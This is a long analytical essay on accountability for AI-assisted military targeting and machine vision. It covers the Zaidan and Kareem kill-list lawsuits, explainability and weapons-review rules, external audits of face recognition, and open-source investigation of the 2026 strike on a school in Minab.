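In March 2017, Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, two journalists who had interviewed militants, sued the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies. They believed that the United States had put them on a secret list of terrorists it was prepared to kill. Zaidan's part of the case started when he found his name in a leaked intelligence document called SKYNET, which identified potential terrorists from patterns in their communications, social media posts and travel. The analysis was automated, but the case didn't involve machine vision.

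Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claim in *Zaidan v. Trump* in June 2018. She accepted for the sake of argument that he was on the SKYNET list, but he had alleged nothing that connected that list to the kill list. He hadn't claimed that the United States had attacked anyone named in SKYNET. Zaidan was unusual in knowing that an analysis had flagged him, but this didn't help him because only the government's records could show what officials had done with the result.

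Kareem, an American citizen, narrowly escaped five air attacks in Syria in summer 2016. Judge Collyer let three of his constitutional claims proceed. The government then offered to read a written statement from him and consider whether it had targeted him or was thinking of doing so. Kareem declined and asked to see the information the government already had so he could rebut it.

He wanted to know whether and why the United States had targeted him, how it made such decisions, and whether it had carried out the five attacks. The government refused to answer, citing the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold information from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. In September 2019, Collyer dismissed the case, *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. She accepted that a person who learned he was a target could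 change his behaviour to avoid attack, and that the answers could expose intelligence sources and methods.

Kareem had proposed, as a compromise, that only the court and lawyers with security clearances see the secret material. American criminal courts have procedures for this, and if the government won't disclose secrets that matter to the defence, it may have to drop the charges. Collyer ruled that those protections don't apply when someone sues the government. Kareem would therefore have had a better chance of seeing the evidence against him if the United States had prosecuted him for terrorism.

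Collyer read classified statements from the heads of the agencies to decide whether the information was secret. She did not rule on whether anyone had wrongly put Kareem on a list. Letting a cleared person read a file does little for the person affected if the reader has no power to judge the decision in it.

At the appeal hearing in November 2020, a government lawyer argued that courts could not review a decision to kill a citizen when state secrets were involved. "Do you appreciate how extraordinary that proposition is?" Judge Patricia Millett asked him, Courthouse News reported. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on that argument in *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021). It replaced Collyer's dismissal with one based on Kareem's lack of standing. Standing requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy.

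On the facts Kareem alleged, the judges found it implausible that the United States had carried out any of the five attacks and had aimed at him personally. Syria and Russia were bombing the same areas, and the Syrian government had a record of killing journalists. Kareem said a Hellfire missile, a type used on American drones, destroyed one of his team's vehicles, but his lawyer conceded that he couldn't be certain of the type. The court also worried that if his evidence were enough, anyone with a phone and some contact with militants could sue after several explosions nearby.

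That worry is reasonable, and Syria may well have been responsible. But Kareem needed evidence of who had fired the missiles before he could ask the government whether it had fired them. Even if he had found it, the government could have invoked state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reason, according to the legal charity Reprieve.

Al-Rawi's family would not have Kareem's difficulty in showing who fired, because the United States has admitted that it did. But nobody can sue the United States without Congress's consent, and the main law that allows negligence claims against the government excludes claims over combat and injuries suffered abroad. Collyer noted that Congress would have to create any remedy for people in Kareem's position.

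### What a commander has to check

The law of war already requires commanders to check their targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If they doubt whether a school is being used for military purposes, Article 52 requires them to presume that it isn't. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also calls for feasible precautions to verify targets.

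In the Lieber Institute article, Sullivan argues that a commander can't verify a target properly without knowing what information led the software to propose it and how the software weighed that information. He wants armed forces to make explainability a priority again. He also cites the rule of proportionality, which requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against expected military advantage. Germany has said that "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible, so software that reduced the comparison to a single score would hide a judgement that the law expects a person to make.

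Sullivan's argument is strongest when a recommendation is all the commander has. If software labels a man a fighter because of hundreds of small patterns in his movements, there may be nothing else to check. But if it labels a building a barracks, an analyst can look at a new picture or search for the building's name, and discover a mistake without knowing why the software made it. Article 57 requires verifying the target, and an explanation of the model is one possible way to do this.

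He also accepts that details of how these systems work should stay highly classified. His proposal would give an explanation to commanders but not to the public. A family would benefit only if the explanation prevented the strike, or if someone preserved it and later let an investigator read it.

In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), Anneken, Burkart and colleagues describe what explanations for an operator might look like. They want an explanation at every layer of a system, from the object detector to the rules used to assess a threat. Some of the researchers work for HENSOLDT, a German company that makes military sensors, and the others work for a Fraunhofer research institute.

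In the researchers' main example, a submarine's periscope camera finds three vessels. The software labels two as civilian but can't classify the third. It scores "training ship", which the researchers treat as more civilian than military, at 28% and "patrol boat" at 20%. After a warning appears, the officer opens a heat map for each label. The map for "patrol boat", the military label, highlights something at the front of the ship. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

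The heat map is useful because it points to an object that an officer can recognise and check. But the researchers chose the picture to make their case and did not test the interface on officers. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect such good results in general. The warning also depended on the model being unsure. If it had given "patrol boat" 95%, the officer might never have opened the map. In the researchers' second example, software guarding a military camp can't tell whether a group of people is playing, running or digging. The officer can see from a closer camera that they are children, without needing the explanation.

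The log may be the most useful part of the design for an investigator. It records what the system showed and each click the officer made, including the one required to confirm having seen a warning before going on. These records would settle many disputes about who knew what, but they could also help an organisation blame an officer who clicked through 200 warnings in a shift.

### Can testing and judgement be enough?

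The philosopher Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people can reasonably trust a system they don't understand. If an opaque targeting system works as intended under a wide range of test conditions, soldiers can reasonably consider it capable and reliable. We trust other people without seeing into their minds, and armies have long trusted dogs. Wood therefore proposes that soldiers think of themselves as a system's handlers. A dog handler learns to sense when the animal is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for letting it off the leash. Wood adds that a system whose explanations are sometimes wrong may deserve less trust than one that gives no explanations.

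Testing can justify trust in a detector, but it takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a detector mistakes fewer than one bus in 1,000 for a launcher, testers must show it about 3,000 buses without a single mistake, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That result covers only conditions like those in the test. Meeting the same standard for every combination of five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather would require about 60,000 buses. Maven's reported drop in accuracy between Afghanistan and the Philippines shows how much conditions can matter.

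Wood's critics could also point to a weakness in the comparison with a dog. A handler's feel for a dog comes from long experience with that dog. When contractors retrain a detector overnight, as they reportedly did for tanks in snow, it may behave quite differently from the version its operator had come to know.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take the stricter position that armed forces should, by default, not deploy opaque systems. They treat judgement as a resource that fatigue and overload use up, and they would have a commander use an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for other decisions. She should first try fully predictable systems or delegate to subordinates. If she still needs the opaque system, she should limit its use, for example to shooting down incoming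 missiles and drones.

This is sensible advice for a well-trained commander, and it gives her a reason to refuse a system her superiors want her to use. It would probably be harder to hold her to account for following it. Wood and Rebera say the commander's assessment of her own limits is highly subjective and can't be reduced to general rules, so a tribunal would have little to compare it with. If someone had kept records, a tribunal could still examine what she knew about the detector's errors, what limits she set and whether she had slept.

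The geographer Louise Amoore raises a different objection in her book *Cloud Ethics* (2020). She doubts that opening the black box would settle who is responsible, because it wouldn't give a clear view of the algorithm. Algorithms routinely hide alternatives by reducing many possible results to a single output. With the imaginary launcher detector described earlier, an analyst who sees "launcher, 92%" doesn't see that the score would have been 23% without the supposed tube on the roof, or that last month's version of the model might have called the vehicle a bus.

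Amoore's argument is a good reason not to expect too much from source code or a heat map, but it doesn't count against keeping records. An armed force could log the second most likely label, the scores from the previous version of the model and any analyst's disagreement. Each would show an investigator an alternative that the final output left out.

### Weapons reviews and American policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before a weapon enters service. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a weapon with a vision model, reviewers would need to know how often the model mistakes civilian objects for military ones, and in what conditions. They may not need to know how the model distinguishes them, unless commanders plan to use the weapon where nobody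 has tested it.

These reviews have two large gaps. The protocol doesn't require states to publish them, so a family can't find out whether the reviewers foresaw the mistake that killed their relative. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only proposes targets counts as a means or method of warfare. If it doesn't, a state could review a missile without reviewing the software that helped choose its target.

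The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

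The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Maven Smart System doesn't fit that definition, because a commander approves the strike. An officer who accepts a proposed target after two seconds may have little more control than someone who switched on an autonomous weapon, but the senior review is designed for autonomous weapons.

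The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover both kinds of system. One requires AI to be "traceable". As Anneken and colleagues restate it, this means that technical experts should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent and auditable. A department could meet that standard by documenting how it built a detector and still be unable to say whether the detector contributed to a particular strike. The principle also gives affected people no right to see anything.

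Sullivan thinks governments have been moving away from explainability. NATO's first AI strategy called for military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". In its revised strategy, NATO recommits to the same principles but sets no goals for explainability. In 2023, the United States and other countries adopted a non-binding declaration on military AI that calls for auditable methods and documentation but doesn't mention explainability.

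### The talks in Geneva

New international rules are unlikely to fill these gaps soon. Member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented them from agreeing to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

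On 21 November, the 128 member states instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) carried the Associated Press's blunter summary that efforts to set rules had "run aground".

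Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not have helped the families in Minab, because the UN describes these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and people reportedly approved the strike on the school. Separate UN discussions cover military AI more broadly. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new forum on its governance, and ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported another effort in October. These seem better places to ask what records a targeting platform should keep.

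### What could stand in for public disclosure?

States don't need a treaty to let people other than the operators examine these systems. Several arrangements could partly substitute for public disclosure, and each would give an affected family something different.

Field testing by an independent laboratory could prevent deaths, as the National Physical Laboratory's face-matching tests might prevent wrongful arrests. The laboratory would have to cover the places where commanders plan to use the detector, and repeat the tests after each retraining. An armed force has good reason to keep detailed results secret, but it could share them with legislators who have security clearance, and confirm to the public that the detector was tested in conditions similar to those in which it would be used.

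A mandatory log of AI use would help investigators most. For each target, it could record which model marked the object, the version, the threshold, the score, what the analyst opened and who approved the strike. Using the sealed-envelope method described earlier, the armed force could publish a fingerprint of the day's log each night. If someone later altered an embarrassing entry, an auditor would find that the log no longer matched the fingerprint. A match wouldn't show that the original entries were true, or that officers had recorded everything.

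Somebody outside the chain of command has to be able to read the log. The Pentagon has an inspector general with cleared staff, but the law lets the defence secretary stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, as long as he informs Congress. An auditor who reported to Congress or a court and whom the secretary couldn't stop would be a stronger check. Britain uses cleared lawyers called special advocates in some national security cases. They see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person, but they generally can't discuss it with that person afterwards.

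An auditor for targeting would therefore need permission to publish at least whether the country carried out the strike, whether software helped to select the target, and whether anyone broke the rules. These answers would not normally reveal a threshold or a source. If one did, the auditor could delay publishing it and announce the delay.

Legislators can question ministers and generals in public, and they control military budgets. They can also receive secret answers in closed sessions, though they usually can't share them with affected families. In July, senators demanded the Pentagon's findings on Minab, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. Legislators therefore need to back their questions with penalties. Congress could withhold part of a programme's budget until the Pentagon answers.

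Armed forces could easily improve their published harm reviews. In 2017, Congress ordered the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in its operations, and such a report could state whether AI helped to find, propose or rank the target of each strike. "Unknown" should be an allowed answer, because having to publish it repeatedly would give an armed force a reason to keep better records.

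Compensation requires the least disclosure. An armed force can pay a family once it accepts that its strike killed a civilian, without saying how it chose the target, so protecting secrets is no reason to refuse payment. But payment without an explanation can leave the family wondering whether their relative was the intended target, and can leave a faulty detector in use.

| Arrangement | What an affected family would get | What it would still lack |
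|---|---|---|
| Field testing | A lower risk of a mistaken strike; later, evidence of what commanders knew about errors | Any account of its own case |
| Mandatory log | Evidence that survives until someone investigates | Access to it |
| Cleared auditor | An independent finding, and a minimum answer if the law allows one | The evidence behind the finding |
| Legislative questions | Public pressure, and sometimes a public answer | Control over whether anyone asks |
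| Published harm review | Acknowledgement, and a statement of whether AI played a part | A way to question the review |
| Compensation | Money, and sometimes an admission | The reason for the strike |

A log and an independent auditor would do more together than either alone, because the auditor needs records to check and someone has to check them. But most of these arrangements give a family nothing specific until a government accepts that it carried out the strike. Kareem couldn't get an answer about whether a government had done so, and a family in a war with several air forces may not know which government to ask.

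## What can outsiders establish without the operator's help?

Eight days after the strike on the school in Minab, the investigative group Bellingcat worked out where someone had filmed a missile hitting the naval base next door. According to Airwars, Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which pointed to the United States at a time when President Trump was blaming Iran. Bellingcat did this without the Pentagon's records. Outsiders can also test some machine-vision products by giving them pictures and checking the answers. Artists and scholars have examined the images and labels that developers use to train such products.

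### Testing a product that anyone can use

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. They did this without the software's weights, using photographs with known answers. In the two existing collections they examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so they built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker.

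The software products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

An average can hide a gap like this. Suppose a product is wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else. In one of the older collections, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so the product's overall error rate would be 2.3%. In the new collection, 21.3% were darker-skinned women, so the same product's overall error rate would be 8%.

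The portraits had similar lighting and poses, so the companies couldn't easily blame bad photographs. But about 97% of the darker-skinned people came from the African parliaments, so differences in how each country took its portraits could explain part of the gap. Comparing people within South Africa's parliament, where about a fifth of the members had lighter skin, would reduce this problem.

Classifying gender is also a different task from matching faces. The US standards institute, NIST, tested face matchers in 2019 and found that false-match rates differed between some groups by orders of magnitude, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites later work on one reason, which is that similarity scores have different distributions in different groups. If two strangers typically score 0.5 in one group and 0.6 in another,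 a threshold of 0.7 will usually let through more false matches in the second group.

In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) point out that NIST doesn't test cloud services or software that companies don't submit, and that outside experts can't check its secret test images. They designed an audit that outsiders can run and tried it on five cloud services: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram.

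The auditor supplies a list of names, and a program searches the web for recent photographs of each person. Many of the results show somebody else. Suppose a search for a runner returns eight photographs, and one of the face-matching services being audited compares them in pairs. Six of them score near 1 against one another, and the other two score near 0 against every other photograph. The program puts the scores in an eight-by-eight grid and computes the grid's largest eigenvalue, which here roughly equals the size of the biggest matching group. The result is about six, above the program's minimum of four, so the program treats those six photographs as showing the runner. It combines the services' results by a vote and drops any name for which no single group stands out. Then it counts how often each service fails to match two photographs of the same person, and how often each matches photographs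 of two different people.

To check the method, one of the researchers also labelled the faces by hand, which took 200 hours. The program's results matched about 99.5% of the hand labels for celebrities and 97.8% of those for Olympic athletes.

Amazon Rekognition and Verigram were the most accurate services, but both had much higher error rates for Asian women among the celebrities. The athletes showed a different pattern, so Knott and colleagues think it prudent to assume that much of the difference came from the test photographs and not the software. The celebrity test had only ten names in each group, so a few people who are hard to match could change a group's result.

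The method also scores the services partly against their own vote, so if most of them confuse the same two people, it can record the mistake as correct. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where the services are already accurate, which rules out the very poor pictures that police sometimes have to use.

A newer product isn't necessarily fairer. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), the most accurate face recogniser, KP-RPE, did best on edited pictures and stills from security cameras but showed the largest spread between groups on video. The study recommends testing every new version separately for each group. It used synthetic faces, checked against 69,719 real ones to make sure none reproduced a real person.

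All of these tests require access to the system or a copy of it. Knott and colleagues paid for four of the five services they tested, and Verigram gave them free access to the fifth. Anyone with a subscription can repeat the test later and find out whether the company has changed its software. But nobody can buy a subscription to Maven's detectors, and testing a similar commercial product wouldn't reveal the error rates of Maven's. Even with the right product, an auditor who doesn't know what threshold the police use can only report the results for each possible threshold.

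If such an audit showed that the matcher often confuses men like him, the bus driver could use it to argue that his match was weak evidence. The audit couldn't show whether his own match was a mistake.

### Dating a wall from space

For a strike, outsiders can often examine the result even when they can't examine the system. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) compares satellite images of the site from different dates:

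| Date of image | What the image shows | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2013 | The building stands inside the base's outer wall, with guard posts nearby | The building was once part of the base |
| 28 October 2016 | New walls cut it off, it has three new gates, and two guard posts have gone | Any record that still treated it as part of the base was out of date |
| 2017 and 2018 | Paint on the walls and ground resembles that of other local schools | An analyst could have recognised it as a school |
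| 1 December 2025 | People stand in front of the building, and someone has renewed the paint | It was still in use three months before the strike |
| 28 February 2026, 10:23 a.m. | No visible damage | The strike came later |
| 4 March 2026 | Rubble where the western half of the school stood, and damage to at least 12 structures in the base | The attack covered both sites |

Human Rights Watch (2026) narrowed the dates by reviewing more images, about 40 from the past 25 years, and found that the wall went up between February and September 2016. It also found that the first video of the attack appeared online at 11:47 a.m., so the strike came between 10:23 and 11:47. The governor's time of 10:45 and the injured teacher's 11:16 both fall within that window. Airwars quotes a mother who said the school phoned her at 11:08 and her husband arrived at 11:20, just as a missile struck. If phone records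 confirmed her account of the call, the governor's time would be too early.

The damage also shows how precise the attack was. Human Rights Watch counted at least eight structures with direct hits, too many for one stray missile to explain. Several had small round entry holes in the roof, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the attackers had aimed guided weapons at separate buildings. Amnesty International measured about 74 metres between the school and the nearest other target. These findings are good evidence that someone aimed at the school building, but not that they knew it was a school.

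The evidence about the weapon is weaker for the school than for the base. The missile in the video hit the base, and Amnesty identified it as very likely a Tomahawk from its wings and large squared fins. Iranian state television later published photographs of fragments that it said came from the school. Weapons specialists on a project that Airwars co-runs identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, but fragments from the base would look the same, and Amnesty couldn't verify that a similar missile had struck the school.

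Neither Amnesty nor Human Rights Watch could visit the site, and an internet shutdown made it hard to reach witnesses. Amnesty relied partly on a resident of Minab who had contacted four people with direct knowledge, and on a teachers' representative abroad who had heard from two. Human Rights Watch interviewed two people who had spoken to witnesses and relatives. The organisations' findings agree closely but aren't fully independent, because both used satellite images from the same morning and many of the same public statements.

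### How a name enters the record

Iranian officials published several death tolls, and the figures in one of them were inconsistent. Amnesty relays an announcement of at least 110 dead schoolchildren, 66 boys and 54 girls, but those two figures sum to 120. A list of names is easier to check than a total, because a neighbour or relative can point out a child who was left off or one who is still alive.

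Airwars' *Casualty Recording* describes a five-step process that starts with daily monitoring of local-language news and social media for reports of civilian deaths. For Minab, researchers looked for each victim's name, age and relatives in interviews, funeral notices and tributes from organisations such as sports clubs. They then grouped victims by family, so that they wouldn't count the same girl twice if a second report described her as a teacher's daughter.

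Airwars doesn't count a death towards its minimum death toll on a government official's word alone. When the local prosecutor announced 156 dead in April, Airwars researchers looked for independent reports of each person and set the minimum at 152. They could find two of the children, aged nine and twelve, only on the official list, so they recorded the names but left both out of the minimum. By October the minimum was 157, with an upper figure of 168.

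A correction in July shows how the range works. Airwars had recorded the brother and cousin of an injured girl, Hoda, as unnamed victims and counted them only in the upper figure, in case they were already on the list. The researchers then learned that the cousin was eight-year-old Ahmad Soltani. They had already counted both him and Hoda's brother, Mohammad, so the minimum stayed the same.

Airwars still grades the evidence of civilian harm in Minab as "fair", despite 157 names, satellite images and missile fragments. It reserves "confirmed" for cases in which a particular armed force has accepted responsibility. A "fair" grade requires reasonable reporting from two or more credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby. Someone who read "fair" as a measure of the evidence alone would therefore underestimate the evidence from Minab.

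Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports that AP used identifications from the list in its own investigation of the strike.

### What the rubble can't show

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that software proposed the target of a missile strike. The hole in the roof, the missile fragments and the names of the dead would be the same whether software or an officer had proposed it, so after studying them the investigator should still put the chance at 60%.

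The satellite images are the most direct outside evidence about the targeting process, because they show that any database entry describing the school as part of the base had been wrong for more than nine years. They can't show whether an analyst, Maven or both relied on such an entry. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether the military had used AI in the strike. The later reports that Maven had recommended the site came from people involved in the military's own review. Amnesty International wants official investigators to examine how AI may have contributed to the intelligence, the choice of target and the precautions.

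Leaks can sometimes give outsiders material that the operator has not released. In *Military techno-vision*, Saugmann (2019) proposes studying military vision through the traces it leaves in public instead of bargaining for privileged access. One of these traces is a US helicopter's gun-camera video that WikiLeaks published in 2010. It shows attacks in Baghdad in 2007 that killed two Reuters employees and more than a dozen other people.

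The video records what the camera on the gun showed, which nobody could have learned from the bodies or the damaged street. A recording of an analyst's Maven screen might also show a box, a score and the click that accepted it. But outsiders can't count on a leak when they plan an investigation, and whoever releases one can choose what to leave out. WikiLeaks published the longer footage alongside an edited version with commentary, and the edited version drew far more views.

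### Who chose the categories?

Even a leaked screen would show only a detector's existing labels. Suppose an army's detector has the labels "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle", and the people who prepared its training images labelled every pick-up truck as military. A heat map could correctly show that the model responded to a truck's open bed, but it would not show who decided that pick-ups were military, which is what a farmer whose truck had been marked would want to know.

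In their 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined how people had collected and labelled training images, including those in ImageNet. Some ImageNet labels were judgements about strangers. One photograph of a child in sunglasses, for example, had a label for failures and losers. Paglen also made an exhibition about training images and their labels, *From "Apple" to "Anomaly"*. In *Influencing machines* (Paglen and Downey, 2024), the visual-culture scholar Anthony Downey describes the exhibition's subject as datasets that perpetuate racist, sexist and homophobic categories.

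Paglen calls the thinking behind such collections "machine realism". It assumes that a picture corresponds simply to a thing, and that the world divides neatly into categories. To show what this leaves out, he trained networks on categories of his own. One collection, "Omens and Portents", contained rainbows, comets, eclipses and black cats. Paglen explains that a network trained only on comets and cats has to call a plate one or the other, and may choose "comet" because of the plate's curved outline. The answer looks like a finding about the plate, even though the network had no category for plates.

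The explanation methods described earlier mostly take for granted what this work shows, because they start from a label and trace what produced its score. TCAV can test for a concept outside the labels, but someone has to think of the concept first.

One objection is that the gallery displays a different model or dataset from the one in use. The 1,000 ImageNet classes used to train InceptionV1 include almost none of the full dataset's labels for people, so even a classifier trained on ImageNet may not have been trained on the insulting ones. Paglen could look inside his own networks because they were simple, but he doubts he could do the same with newer models without a well-funded laboratory.

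The objection is decisive if someone offers the artwork as evidence about a particular strike. Visitors to the exhibition don't learn which labels Maven uses, but they learn to ask what the labels are, who wrote them and where the pictures came from. An inspector could ask the Pentagon those questions. *Gender Shades* avoided the problem because Buolamwini and Gebru tested the products the companies were selling.

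Downey (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Visions* that military AI continues a colonial habit of mapping and measuring people to control them, and that a predicted threat can prompt an attack as if it were real. He supports this with the history of colonial mapping and with public statements by Palantir and its chief executive. The statements are reasonable evidence of what the company wants its products to do. But neither they nor the history can establish how often a detector mistakes a civilian for a threat, or whether Maven's categories repeat colonial ones.

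An earlier essay, *The Algorithmic Apparatus of Neo-Colonialism* (Downey, 2021), asks whether anyone can hold "operational images" to account. This is Farocki's term for pictures that machines make to be acted on. In Bovens's sense, only the people and organisations that make such images and act on them can be accountable. Downey also asks what a "counter-operational image" would look like, and leaves the question open. Amnesty's satellite pictures from 2013 and 2016 are a plausible answer. Armed forces use pictures like these to choose targets, but Amnesty has marked the new walls and gates on them so that anyone can ask why the military still had the building on its list.
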